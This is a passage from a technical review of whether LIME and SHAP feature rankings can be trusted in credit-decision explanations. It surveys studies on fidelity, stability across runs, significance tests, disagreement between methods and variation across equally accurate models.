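| Real neighbours (reference) | – | 0.0064 | 4.3 points | 4.2% |
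| Real neighbours, redrawn | 8.0% | 0.0064 | 4.4 points | 4.2% |
| Real neighbours, all features shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 | 3.4 points | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 | 8.9 points | 35.9% |

LIME's sampler produced a different top feature in nine cases out of ten. Its surrogates had more than twice the squared disagreement with the model, and 18% of their outputs for real people nearby fell outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability. The anomaly detector flagged about 10% of real people held out for comparison and was roughly three and a half times as likely to flag LIME's samples.

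Burger warns that this comparison mixes two causes, because LIME's sampler both ignores correlations and spreads its samples over the whole population instead of 150 neighbours. The shuffled version shows the effect of broken correlations alone, at least among close neighbours. The top feature changed in 20.4% of cases, compared with 8.0% from redrawing. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the wider spread. If nearly all of a married man's closest neighbours are also married, a regression on them can hardly detect how marriage affects the forest's output. Many of LIME's samples are unmarried, so a regression on those can detect the effect.

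One ranking may therefore apply to people like him and the other to people in general. The experiment doesn't show which is correct, because Burger had no known true ranking to compare them with. The fidelity test also favours the reference, because it uses the same kind of people as the reference samples. Shuffling the realistic samples slightly reduced the error for the person being explained, so realistic samples were not better on every measure.

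Shuffling changed the top-ranked feature in a fifth of cases but left the squared difference between the surrogate and the model almost unchanged. A lender who looked only at this measure of fit would have had no reason to prefer one ranking to the other.

### Anchoring: does the surrogate reproduce her own prediction?

If the model gives an applicant a 35% risk of default but the surrogate gives 22% for the same application, the list of reasons explains a prediction the model didn't make. LIME's software returns the surrogate's prediction for the case alongside R², so a lender can compare that prediction with the model's without extra computation.

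Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) argue that the surrogate's weighted sum for the case should equal the model's output exactly, a requirement they call anchoring. In their example, a bank's model sets a customer's interest rate at 8%. In an anchored explanation, a low debt ratio could subtract 3 percentage points and a short credit history could add 11, for a total of 8.

To test LIME this way, they explained ten predictions on each of 16 datasets, with up to five terms per explanation and the same 5,000 samples for every method. LIME's surrogate differed from the model's own prediction in all 160 cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average error per dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the error was more than half the distance between the two classes.

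LIME often fit the model better on average than anchored explanations, which must match the model's output for the person being explained. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, LIME's fidelity error was 0.094, against 0.104 for the best anchored explanation. Without the anchoring constraint, a surrogate can match the model more closely for other people. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME's advantage grew with its error for the person being explained, with a correlation of 0.92.

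Koriche and colleagues then looked at the samples for which the surrogate gives the same output as for the applicant, which are the people the explanation doesn't distinguish from her. If the explanation captures what mattered, the model should make the same decision for them as it did for her. The researchers call the average departure from this the relevance error. On credit approval data, the model reached the opposite decision for 4.3% of such people under LIME's explanations and 0.7% under anchored ones. LIME's relevance error was higher than that of the anchored explanations on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3.

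Each dataset has only ten cases, and the differences on single datasets are often small compared with the variation between cases, so the consistency across datasets is stronger evidence. More samples didn't help LIME. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number of samples, anchored explanations fitted to 100 samples had a lower relevance error than LIME explanations fitted to 100,000.

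A simpler test on credit data gave a similar result. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) treated the explanation of a positive prediction as a rule and applied it to other people in the test data. LIME's rules had false-positive rates of 19.8% on FICO credit data, 15.7% on German credit data and 3.3% on a loan dataset, while the other explanation methods in the comparison produced no false positives.

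Anchoring does not guarantee that the features are ranked correctly. An explanation that gave +11 points to the debt ratio and −3 to credit history would also add up to 8, but it would rank the two features in the wrong order. Koriche and colleagues generated samples by switching yes-or-no indicators independently, so an invented applicant could be in two income ranges at once, and their relevance figures include these impossible applicants.

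SHAP is designed so that its attributions always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, a requirement known as the sum property. But a letter that shows only the three largest attributions loses this property, because the omitted features also contributed to the total.

### Variants designed to fit better

Researchers have tried to raise LIME's fidelity by changing the samples, the surrogate or the kernel width. The simplest change to the samples is to use real records instead of drawing from normal distributions. The R package iml includes a local surrogate that does this, according to the R Project's documentation. Knab and colleagues list more elaborate methods, including ALIME, which uses an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild records), and SEGAL, which trains a generative model to produce samples resembling the data.

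*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which changes both LIME's samples and its surrogate. It draws samples from a ball around the case and fits a formula made of straight segments, whose slope can change at thresholds. Across five datasets and three types of model, its typical error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an older method that also samples from a ball but keeps a straight-line formula, reduced the error by 47%, so better placed samples account for much of the improvement. For a neural network on credit data, at LIME's default kernel width, the typical error was 65 points with LIME, 32 with LEMON and 31 with HF-LIME.

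An error of 31 points is still very large. At a kernel width of 0.1, the errors on the same network were 0.9 points for HF-LIME and 3.2 for LIME. The size of the region therefore mattered more than the method, and Shrestha and colleagues say that LIME's default width is not truly local. HF-LIME also samples from a ball that extends equally in every direction, so its samples, like LIME's, ignore correlations between features.

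HF-LIME can also rank a feature highly when it has no effect near the applicant being explained. Its formula contains terms that are zero on one side of a threshold and change steadily on the other. It scores a feature by adding up the coefficients of all the feature's terms, including those that are zero for the applicant. If debt raises the risk only above 20,000, an applicant who owes 5,000 can still get a large score for debt.

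*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) approximates the model's boundary between approval and rejection near the applicant. It takes nearby points, changes each one just enough to flip the model's decision, then changes it again just enough to flip it back. The resulting pairs lie on either side of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic surrogate to them. Over 18 combinations of dataset and model, the best version of ABLE had an average R² of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. On credit-default data with a standard neural network, the figures were 0.983 and 0.412. LIME beat every version of ABLE in only one combination, on census data, where its R² was 0.946 and that of the best ABLE version was 0.874.

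Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE had to match the model within a small radius of the case, while LIME had to match it over a much wider spread. Widening ABLE's radius from 0.2 to 1 lowered its R² only from 0.908 to 0.890, but LIME's samples usually lie even further from the case. The comparison therefore can't show how much of ABLE's lead over LIME comes from its method and how much from an easier test.

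ABLE also differs slightly in what it explains: it shows which features separate the applicant from the nearest people who would get the opposite decision. A rejected applicant may find this more useful than a description of how the model behaves near her own file. But three of ABLE's four versions need the model's gradients, which a black-box model does not provide. The fourth uses only the model's outputs and had an average R² of 0.831.

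Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, kept LIME's approach but replaced the weighted sum with a neural decision tree, in which smooth transitions replace the sharp splits of an ordinary tree. They tested it on a neural network with four hidden layers:

| Dataset | R², weighted sum | R², ordinary tree | R², neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
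| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree beat the weighted sum on seven of the eight datasets, by 0.03 to 0.66. On California Housing, an ordinary tree achieved most of the gain. On Ames Housing, which has the most features, the weighted sum was the best of the three. The neural tree's explanations also varied more between runs on every dataset.

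Tuning the kernel width helped much less. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested OptiLIME, which searches for a width that balances fit and repeatability in each case. Compared with their standard LIME, it raised R² on six datasets, by at most 0.09, and lowered it on two, by 0.07 and 0.14. Because OptiLIME trades some fit for repeatability, these results don't show the best fit that tuning could reach.

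### Whether a better fit gives a better ranking

None of these three studies compared its rankings with a known correct order. Shrestha and colleagues measured only how closely the surrogate's outputs matched the model's and how much that match varied. The other two also measured how much explanations changed between runs or similar cases, but a consistent ranking can still be wrong.

A close fit does constrain the ranking in some conditions. If a model is a weighted sum near the applicant and the samples vary each feature independently, a surrogate that matches its outputs exactly must have the same coefficients. When the match is only approximate, correlation determines how much room for error remains. Take two surrogates that are identical except that one gives income 10 points more per standard deviation and rent 10 points less. Their outputs differ by

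$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g_1-g_2)^2\bigr]=2\,\delta^2\,(1-\rho)$$

where δ is the weight moved, here 0.10, and ρ is the correlation between income and rent in the samples. With independent samples, the squared difference is 0.02, or a typical gap of 14 points, which a fit score would probably register. With a correlation of 0.95, it is 0.001, or about 3 points. In Burger's census experiment, even the surrogates fitted to real neighbours had a typical error of 8 points.

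Realistic samples keep the explanation to people the model was trained to handle, but when two features are correlated, the surrogate's fit gives little evidence about which should rank higher. Sampling the features independently separates them but makes the samples less realistic.

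## Does the same ranking come back on a second run or for a nearly identical person?

A lender that runs LIME twice on one application can get two different lists of reasons, because LIME draws new random samples each time. These differences have nothing to do with the lender's model, and they shrink as the lender uses more samples. The lists can also differ between two applicants whose files are almost the same. That may be the same sampling noise, or it may reflect a real difference in how the model treats the two people.

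### Two runs on the same person

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast-cancer dataset. The model was a forest of 500 trees, and each run used 1,000 perturbed samples and listed five of the 30 features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

They also compared 20 runs on one record, pair by pair. The same two features took the top two places every time, but only 61% of pairs agreed on which came first, as would happen if 15 runs put one feature first and five put the other. The top-five lists had an average Jaccard overlap (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.59, so two lists shared between three and four features on average.

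LIME's rankings were much less stable for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. Across repeated runs, the top-five lists for two patients had average overlaps of 0.26 and 0.18, so two runs on the same patient shared about two features out of five, or fewer, on average.

These experiments used a fifth of LIME's default 5,000 samples. Sampling noise falls with the square root of the number of samples, so it would be a little under half as large at the default. Some explanations are also stable across runs. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants whom COMPAS had rated high-risk. The same five features, including race and age, came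 up consistently for both.

### Why close scores swap places

Suppose that over many runs an applicant's score for late payments averages 0.30 and her score for debt averages 0.22, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. A run puts them in the wrong order only if the gap, which averages 0.08, falls to zero or below. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often any random quantity can stray that far from its average. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, use it to show that for two independent scores with an average gap of Δ and variances s₁² and s₂²,

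$$P(\text{right order}) \ge 1-\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{\Delta^2}$$

In the example, the bound is 1 − (0.0004 + 0.0004)/0.0064 = 0.875, so late payments rank first in at least 87.5% of runs. The bound is cautious because it holds for any distribution of scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the figure is 99.8%.

If debt averages 0.28 instead, the gap is only 0.02, though LIME estimates each score as precisely as before, typically to within 7% of its value. The bound falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. If the estimates follow bell curves, 76% of runs get the order right, and two runs disagree about the leading reason more than a third of the time. To make this order as dependable as the first, the lender would need 16 times as many samples, because a gap a quarter as wide requires noise a quarter as large.

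LIME computes all its scores from the same samples, so they may not be independent. Without the independence assumption, the guarantee in the first example drops from 87.5% to 75%. Conti, Daka and colleagues extend the bound to a top-k set by adding the possible errors for every pair with one feature on the list and one off it. A list of three features chosen from 20 has 51 such pairs, although those near the cut-off usually account for most of the risk.

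A theorem in *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of samples sufficient to bring LIME's scores close to their long-run values. That number grows at least sixteenfold with each added feature, and about 160,000-fold when the kernel width in the formula falls from 1 to 0.5. Real explanations need far fewer samples than this worst-case guarantee, but the narrower kernels that improve the surrogate's fit near the applicant still make its scores noisier.

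### Drawing samples until the order settles

Zhou and colleagues designed S-LIME to choose the number of samples for each case. It first picks the feature most correlated with the model's outputs, then repeatedly adds the one most correlated with what the earlier picks leave unexplained. At each step, it compares the two leading candidates and estimates whether a new set of samples would rank them in the same order. If that is too uncertain, S-LIME calculates how many samples it needs and starts again with that many.

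On the breast-cancer record, with a limit of 10,000 samples, S-LIME returned the same top four features in the same order in all 20 runs. The average overlap for the top five was 0.85. Since the lists differed only in their fifth feature, about 45% of pairs of runs disagreed about it. The two features that appeared in fifth place had nearly the same effect near that record. On the sepsis model, with a limit of 100,000 samples, the top-five overlap rose from 0.26 to 1.0 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for the other.

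S-LIME needs a limit on the number of samples it draws because a model can give two features exactly the same local weight. No number of samples will separate such features, and a list that puts one above the other is arbitrary.

### Testing the order and testing the set

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests that a lender could apply to scores it has already computed. To test the order, they first check whether the top feature leads every other feature by more than noise would explain. If it does, they compare the second feature with everything below it, and continue down the ranking until a comparison fails. The ranks that pass are verified, though there may be none, and the probability that any of them is wrong is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. When all scores are equally noisy, a feature usually passes at the 5%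 level if it leads the next one by about 2.8 standard deviations of a single score.

To test a top-k set, they fix k in advance and compare each feature on the list with each feature off it, ignoring the order within the list. Suppose late payments score 0.30, debt 0.28 and short credit history 0.22, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, and every other feature scores far lower. The order test verifies no ranks, because late payments lead debt by only one standard deviation. The set test with k = 2 passes, because debt leads credit history by three. The lender could therefore name the two main reasons but not their order.

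In LIME's default tabular version, two features' scores need to be about 1.8 percentage points apart before the test will confirm their order. This estimate assumes that a quarter of the 5,000 samples fall in the applicant's bin and that the surrogate typically misses the model's outputs by 20 percentage points, which gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.65 points.

The tests assume that the scores are independent, follow bell curves, have known variances and are unbiased. Unbiased here means only that the scores average to what the method would give with unlimited samples. Independence holds for Shapley Sampling, which estimates SHAP's values more slowly by drawing separate samples for each feature. It can fail for KernelSHAP, which, like LIME, uses the same samples for every feature. Goldwasser and Hooker looked for tests that allow for correlated scores, but those required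 assumptions they found at least as troubling.

In practice, the tests stayed within their permitted error rates. Goldwasser and Hooker trained neural networks on five datasets, took 30 cases from each and ran two SHAP estimators 50 times per case. The limit held in all 60 combinations of dataset, estimator, test and permitted error rate. However, the tests often verified few ranks. For more than a quarter of applicants in the German credit data, they could not confirm even the top-ranked feature at a 5% error rate. The median applicant had one verified rank.

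A lender that gets this result cannot simply add samples until the test passes, because every extra look at the data is another chance of a false pass. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two sequential versions that avoid the problem:

- **A stricter test at every look.** This version calculates how many times more likely the scores are if the leading feature is truly ahead than if it isn't. It stops when that ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where α is the permitted rate of false passes and β the permitted rate of misses. With α at 10% and β at 20%, the ratio must reach 8.
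- **Fresh samples for unresolved pairs.** When the test cannot separate two features, this version discards their samples and draws new ones, choosing the number according to the gap and the noise. It is efficient only if each feature has its own samples, so it suits Shapley Sampling but not KernelSHAP.

Both kept their error rates within the limit wherever they produced a result. With up to 50,000 samples and a 10% error rate, the stricter test verified which features were in KernelSHAP's top five on all five datasets. It could not verify the order of those features often enough to produce a result on any dataset.

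For LIME, Goldwasser and Hooker ran S-LIME with tighter thresholds and up to 100,000 samples. With a permitted error rate of 10%, the worst error rate for the top two features was 6%, on German credit data. For the top five, they recorded no errors on three datasets and had no result for the other two. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they cover only cases where it verified the ranking in at least 90% of runs. They also had to set a small tolerance to keep S-LIME fast, and found that larger values occasionally made it accept a ranking as settled when it wasn't.

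### k-stability

A lender can also measure noise directly by running the explainer many times. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, estimate the distribution of each feature's score across runs and calculate the distance between distributions, which is 0 when two are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair is at least a threshold distance apart, which they set at 0.9.

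For two equally noisy scores that follow bell curves, their formula puts this threshold at a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. Goldwasser and Hooker's 5% test needs about 2.8, so the two thresholds are nearly the same. With scores of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the distance between the first two is only 0.55, so the ranking fails for the top two scores.

Conti, Parafita and Brando trained a random forest on each of four datasets, then ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 cases per dataset, with the same number of samples. Conti, Daka and colleagues did a simpler count on the same datasets. For each run, they recorded the smallest set of features that made up 80% of the total attribution, then counted how many of 50 cases had the same set in every run.

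| Dataset | SHAP more k-stable | LIME more k-stable | Same set in every run, SHAP | Same set in every run, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 100% | 0% | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Heart disease | 64% | 26% | 25 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Mobile phone prices | 84% | 4% | 41 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

SHAP was more repeatable on every dataset. On the churn and diabetes data, it used enough samples that its scores were identical in every run. LIME was least repeatable on the phone data, where the set given by its average scores did not appear in any single run for five of the 50 cases.

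A longer list can be steadier than a shorter one. On the churn data, LIME's top four features were clearly separate from the rest in about 30% of cases, and its top six in about 60%. A lender that always cuts the list at four would often cut between two features that LIME does not clearly separate. The check also doesn't need 50 runs. Conti, Parafita and Brando got similar distances with fewer, except on the phone data, where five runs made the features look more separate than they were.

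### Deterministic and Bayesian variants

The simplest way to make LIME repeatable is to fix the seed of its random number generator. LIME then returns the same ranking every time, but another seed might have produced a different one, and the applicant has no way to know whether it would have.

*DLIME* (2019) replaces the random samples with real training records. It sorts the training data into clusters of similar records, finds the cluster containing most of the case's nearest neighbours, and fits a linear regression to the records in that cluster. Zhou and colleagues object that this requires access to the training data and works poorly where few records lie near the case. Features such as income and rent are also correlated in real records, so the regression has little basis for ranking one above the other, even though it returns the same order every time.

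In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) kept the random samples and reported the uncertainty instead. Their BayesLIME can give the same scores as LIME, with a range around each that should contain the long-run score 95% of the time. For one COMPAS defendant, the ranges from 100 samples overlapped so much that no feature was clearly first, but with 2,000 samples sex was clearly the most important. On German credit data, 96.9% of the ranges computed from 100 samples contained the score that LIME gave with 10,000. The same approach applied to KernelSHAP produced ranges that were somewhat too narrow, with 89.6% containing the corresponding score.

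BayesLIME can also estimate in advance how many more samples a case needs to reach a chosen precision. For pictures of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and reached 20,000 at stricter ones. Any fixed number of samples, including LIME's default, will therefore be more than some cases need and too few for others.

### Nearly identical people

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced an early measure of how much explanations differ between similar cases. They look for the neighbour whose explanation differs most from the original, relative to how much the two cases differ:

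$$\hat{L}(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\le \epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here φ(x) is the full list of scores for case *x*, and ε sets how far away a neighbour may be. The measure is called a local Lipschitz estimate, after the mathematical term for a limit on how fast a function can change. A high value means that a tiny edit to someone's file can produce very different scores. No particular value counts as acceptable, so the measure is useful mainly for comparing methods.

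Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that, on a simple problem with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear model, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between close neighbours. On pictures of handwritten digits, faint random noise barely changed the model's probabilities but changed LIME's explanations dramatically. The researchers concluded that methods that query a model with altered inputs are less stable than gradient-based methods. They tried only 40 neighbours per case for LIME and SHAP because each explanation is slow to compute, so there may be neighbours whose explanations differ even more.

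The measure mixes instability between runs with instability between similar people. Suppose two people's files differ by 0.01 and sampling noise alone moves the scores by 0.03. The ratio is 3, even if the model treats both people identically. Slack and colleagues' results suggest that noise matters here, since they reduced instability on this measure by an average of 53% across LIME and SHAP, largely by choosing more informative samples. To isolate the effect of a small change in someone's file, a tester would first have to explain each file with enough samples to make its ranking stable between runs.

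Once noise is removed, a remaining difference between two similar people's rankings may be correct. If a lender's model has a threshold at 20,000 of debt, applicants just above and just below it can get different predictions for different reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the model wants to see every influence, including erratic ones, while someone studying the underlying subject, such as why people default, wants only the patterns that persist among similar cases. A rejected applicant is closer to the person debugging, since she wants to know what the model did with her file.

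Mathematical results also link the stability of explanations to the model. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove that several explainers, including SHAP, must give similar explanations to similar cases at a rate that depends on how smooth the model is. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, in a version of LIME that samples continuously around the case, the explanation can change by at most *M*/2σ for each unit of change in the case. Here *M* is the model's steepest slope and σ is the spread of the samples. Halving the spread makes the explanation more local but doubles this limit. Default tabular LIME has no such limit, because its scores jump at the edges of bins.

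### When a repeatable ranking is wrong

All of these tests and repairs compare a ranking with what the same method would produce with more runs or samples. Goldwasser and Hooker treated the most frequent ranking as correct. Slack and colleagues used LIME's own scores from 10,000 samples as the reference. Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a formula whose local weights they could calculate, but reported only how well the runs agreed with one another.

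A score's average squared error is its variance, or noise, plus the square of its bias, which is the difference between its long-run average and the quantity it is supposed to represent. More samples reduce only the variance. Slack and colleagues prove a version of this for BayesLIME. With unlimited samples, the uncertainty about each score falls to zero, but the mismatch between the linear surrogate and the model remains.

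In the earlier decision-tree example, LIME gave debt +10 points even though changing the applicant's debt alone would not alter her prediction. Those points are a bias of this kind. With 5,000 samples, the score might vary by half a point between runs. With 500,000, it would vary by a tenth as much but stay around +10, so debt would more easily pass any test of whether it ranks first.

Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of error in an experiment with known answers. They used a decision tree to divide artificial data with eight features into six groups, and gave each group its own rule based on three of the features. They then trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. In three of the six groups, LIME mostly selected the features that divided the data into groups over the ones that decided the outcome within the group. When they cut the spread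 of LIME's samples to a tenth for one of these cases, LIME selected the three features in the local rule. The original lists had some basis, since the dividing features determine which rule applies to a case, but they were wrong about what mattered within the group. Drawing more samples at the original spread would have made the lists more consistent without correcting them.

Conti, Parafita and Brando acknowledge that even a completely unfaithful method can achieve perfect k-stability. An unsteady method can also be more accurate than steadier ones. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough that the researchers could work out the correct scores. LIME was the least steady of the three, but its scores were the closest to correct. A lender could average out that kind of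 noise by running LIME more often, but repeated runs cannot expose a bias that every run shares.

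## Do other methods, or equally accurate models, give the same ranking?

A lender that has averaged out LIME's sampling noise could check the ranking against a second explanation method. LIME and SHAP often rank different features first for the same model, usually because they measure different things. The lender could instead apply LIME to a second model that predicts just as well, but this can also change the ranking, especially when two features carry nearly the same information.

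### How practitioners handle disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Most considered methods to disagree when they picked different top features, gave the same feature opposite signs (19 people) or ranked the top features differently (18). All but one thought the sizes of the scores could not be compared directly, because LIME reports coefficients and SHAP reports shares of a prediction.

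Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position on both lists. Suppose LIME lists late payments, debt and income, while SHAP lists debt, late payments and credit history. Their feature agreement is two thirds and their rank agreement is zero. Two other measures also take signs into account, and the last two compare the order of features that the user chooses, such as salary and credit score.

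One study measured how far six explanation methods agreed across eight models and four datasets. The methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

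Some people choose the explanation that fits their expectations. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and would trust the prediction only if it came with the first. But if the model treated bankruptcy as a good sign, the second explanation would expose the fault.

### LIME and SHAP on the same credit model

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP and LIME on a model trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The model combined four boosted-tree models with a neural network and used 17 input columns. They ranked the columns by average SHAP score over 100 applicants and by LIME scores from 50 applicants.

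The two top-ten lists shared eight features, only about two more than two random lists of ten from the 17 features would share. Among those eight, Kendall's tau was 0.43, which means that 8 of the 28 pairs were in opposite orders. The top-three lists shared only one feature. LIME's first feature, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP, and SHAP's first, the loan's size relative to income, came third under LIME.

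These averages over many people don't show how often the two methods would give one applicant different reasons. However, the system did combine LIME and SHAP scores for each applicant, by rescaling and averaging them and keeping the top four. Pratama and Tseng now doubt that design. They argue that when two methods agree on which features matter but not on their order, the averaged order comes from the rescaling and doesn't reflect a consensus. They suggest combining the sets of features instead, with equal weight for each.

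### When disagreement means that a method is wrong

Some differences between rankings are errors. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates disagreement between methods from the variation that appears when the same method runs again on the same model. A tester who compares one noisy run of LIME with one noisy run of SHAP can't tell which of these caused a difference. If two programs estimate the same quantity and still differ after enough samples, at least one is wrong. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a faster version for tree models, should agree, given enough samples, if they treat hidden features alike. A method is also wrong if it gives a large score to a feature that the model ignores.

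LIME and SHAP can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. In the earlier decision tree, the risk is 50% for people with top-quarter debt and bottom-quarter income, and 10% for everyone else. The applicant's debt and income are both in the top quarter, so her risk is 10%. LIME gave her debt +10 points and her income −3.3.

SHAP starts from the average risk, which is 12.5%. Revealing her debt first raises the expected risk by 7.5 points to 20%, and revealing her income then lowers it by 10 points to 10%. Revealing her income first lowers the risk by 2.5 points to 10%, and her debt then changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives +3.75 points for debt and −6.25 for income. SHAP therefore ranks income first, while LIME ranks debt first, although both calculations are exact.

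LIME's score for her debt compares her debt range with the other ranges, while SHAP's is debt's share of the gap between her prediction and the average. Neither score shows what would happen if only her debt changed. Her prediction would stay the same, yet both methods count debt against her, so their agreement on the sign would not make it safe to tell her that paying off debt would help.

A specialist can learn something about the model from a disagreement of this kind, in this case that debt and income interact. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, applied this idea in an interface that shows LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP scores side by side with rules extracted from the same random forest, and tried it on German credit data and weather data. Three specialists found it useful for spotting influential features and for avoiding too much trust in predictions. The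 one without a background in explanation methods had more trouble relating the rules to the scores, and a rejected applicant would probably have at least as much trouble.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Changing the model can reverse a ranking even if the prediction stays the same. Suppose two features, *A* and *B*, are almost always equal among past applicants. One model's output is 3*A* + 1.5*B* and another's is 1.5*A* + 3*B*. For an applicant with both features at 3.7, each model returns 16.65. With the same four bins as in the earlier two-feature example, LIME scores *A* at 6 and *B* at 3 under the first model, and the reverse under the second. KernelSHAP scores them at 5.1 and 2.55 under the first model, and also reverses them under the second. It is hard to tell from past data which model is better, because their outputs differ only for people whose *A* and *B*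 differ.

Researchers call a collection of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much explanations vary within such sets. It compared the SHAP rankings of four tree-based models and a logistic regression trained on each of 24 datasets, using only the cases where all five made the same yes-or-no prediction.

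In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. Across 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of pairs with matching predictions differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% had no top-three features in common.

The 76.8% includes cases where two nearly equal features swapped third and fourth place. The models were also not fully equivalent. Predictions counted as matching if the models chose the same class, so one model could give a risk of 51% and another 95%. The logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy, compared with about 82% for the tree models.

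Some differences were still substantial. On census data, the top-ranked features were mainly marital status, family relationship and occupation for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. Among 200 people for whom the two models made the same prediction, the set of top three features differed for 199. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore flag the logistic regression but not XGBoost.

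Thackshanaramana attributes the differences to the type of model rather than chance in training, because XGBoost models trained with different random seeds gave identical rankings. Those rankings were probably identical because XGBoost's training is deterministic unless the user tells it to sample rows or columns, so a new seed changes nothing at the default settings the study used. Neural networks of the same type, which start from random weights, had rank correlations below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons.

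Different models can also give similar rankings. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP rankings across the five models in their ensemble and found an average tau of 0.78. All five rankings had loan grade and loan size relative to income in the top three. In that study, the choice of explanation method affected the order more than the choice of model did.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are collinear, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

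- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable under retraining:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. This differs from stability between runs of LIME on one model.
- **Full:** the ranking orders every pair of features, without ties.

The proof assumes that the training procedure can produce two models that rank a pair of collinear features in opposite orders. For example, income might have a larger attribution than debt-to-income ratio in one model and a smaller one in the other.

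1. A full ranking must put one of them first. Say it is income.
2. If the ranking is stable under retraining, income also comes first for the second model.
3. If the ranking is faithful to the second model, debt-to-income ratio must come first, which is a contradiction.

Starting with debt-to-income ratio leads to the same contradiction with the first model. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem. This theorem concerns rankings across models, whereas an earlier one by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what certain attributions can reveal about a single model.

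The proof assumes that two such models exist, so its practical relevance depends on when they do. Caraker and colleagues show that they must exist if the training procedure favours neither feature and the two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave their relationship to default unchanged. Swapping the features' roles in any model that relies more on income then gives an equally accurate model that relies more on debt-to-income ratio, and training is equally likely to produce either.

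When two features are correlated, boosted trees can exaggerate a small initial difference between them. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so the feature that the first tree picks is credited with most of the information the two share. In an idealised model, the first feature's attribution is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the second's, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 this ratio is 5.3, but in experiments the ratio, measured by how often the trees used each feature, was only 1.3 to 2.5. A random forest trains its trees independently, which brings the two attributions closer together but can make their order random.

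Caraker and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a lender that retrains its model 20 times. Income leads in about half of the models and debt-to-income ratio in the rest, so an applicant's letter might cite either one depending on the random seed. Their experiments suggest that this example is too pessimistic for most correlated pairs:

| Data | Pair of features | Correlation | How often the order flipped |
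|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Largest perimeter, largest area | 0.98 | 48% |
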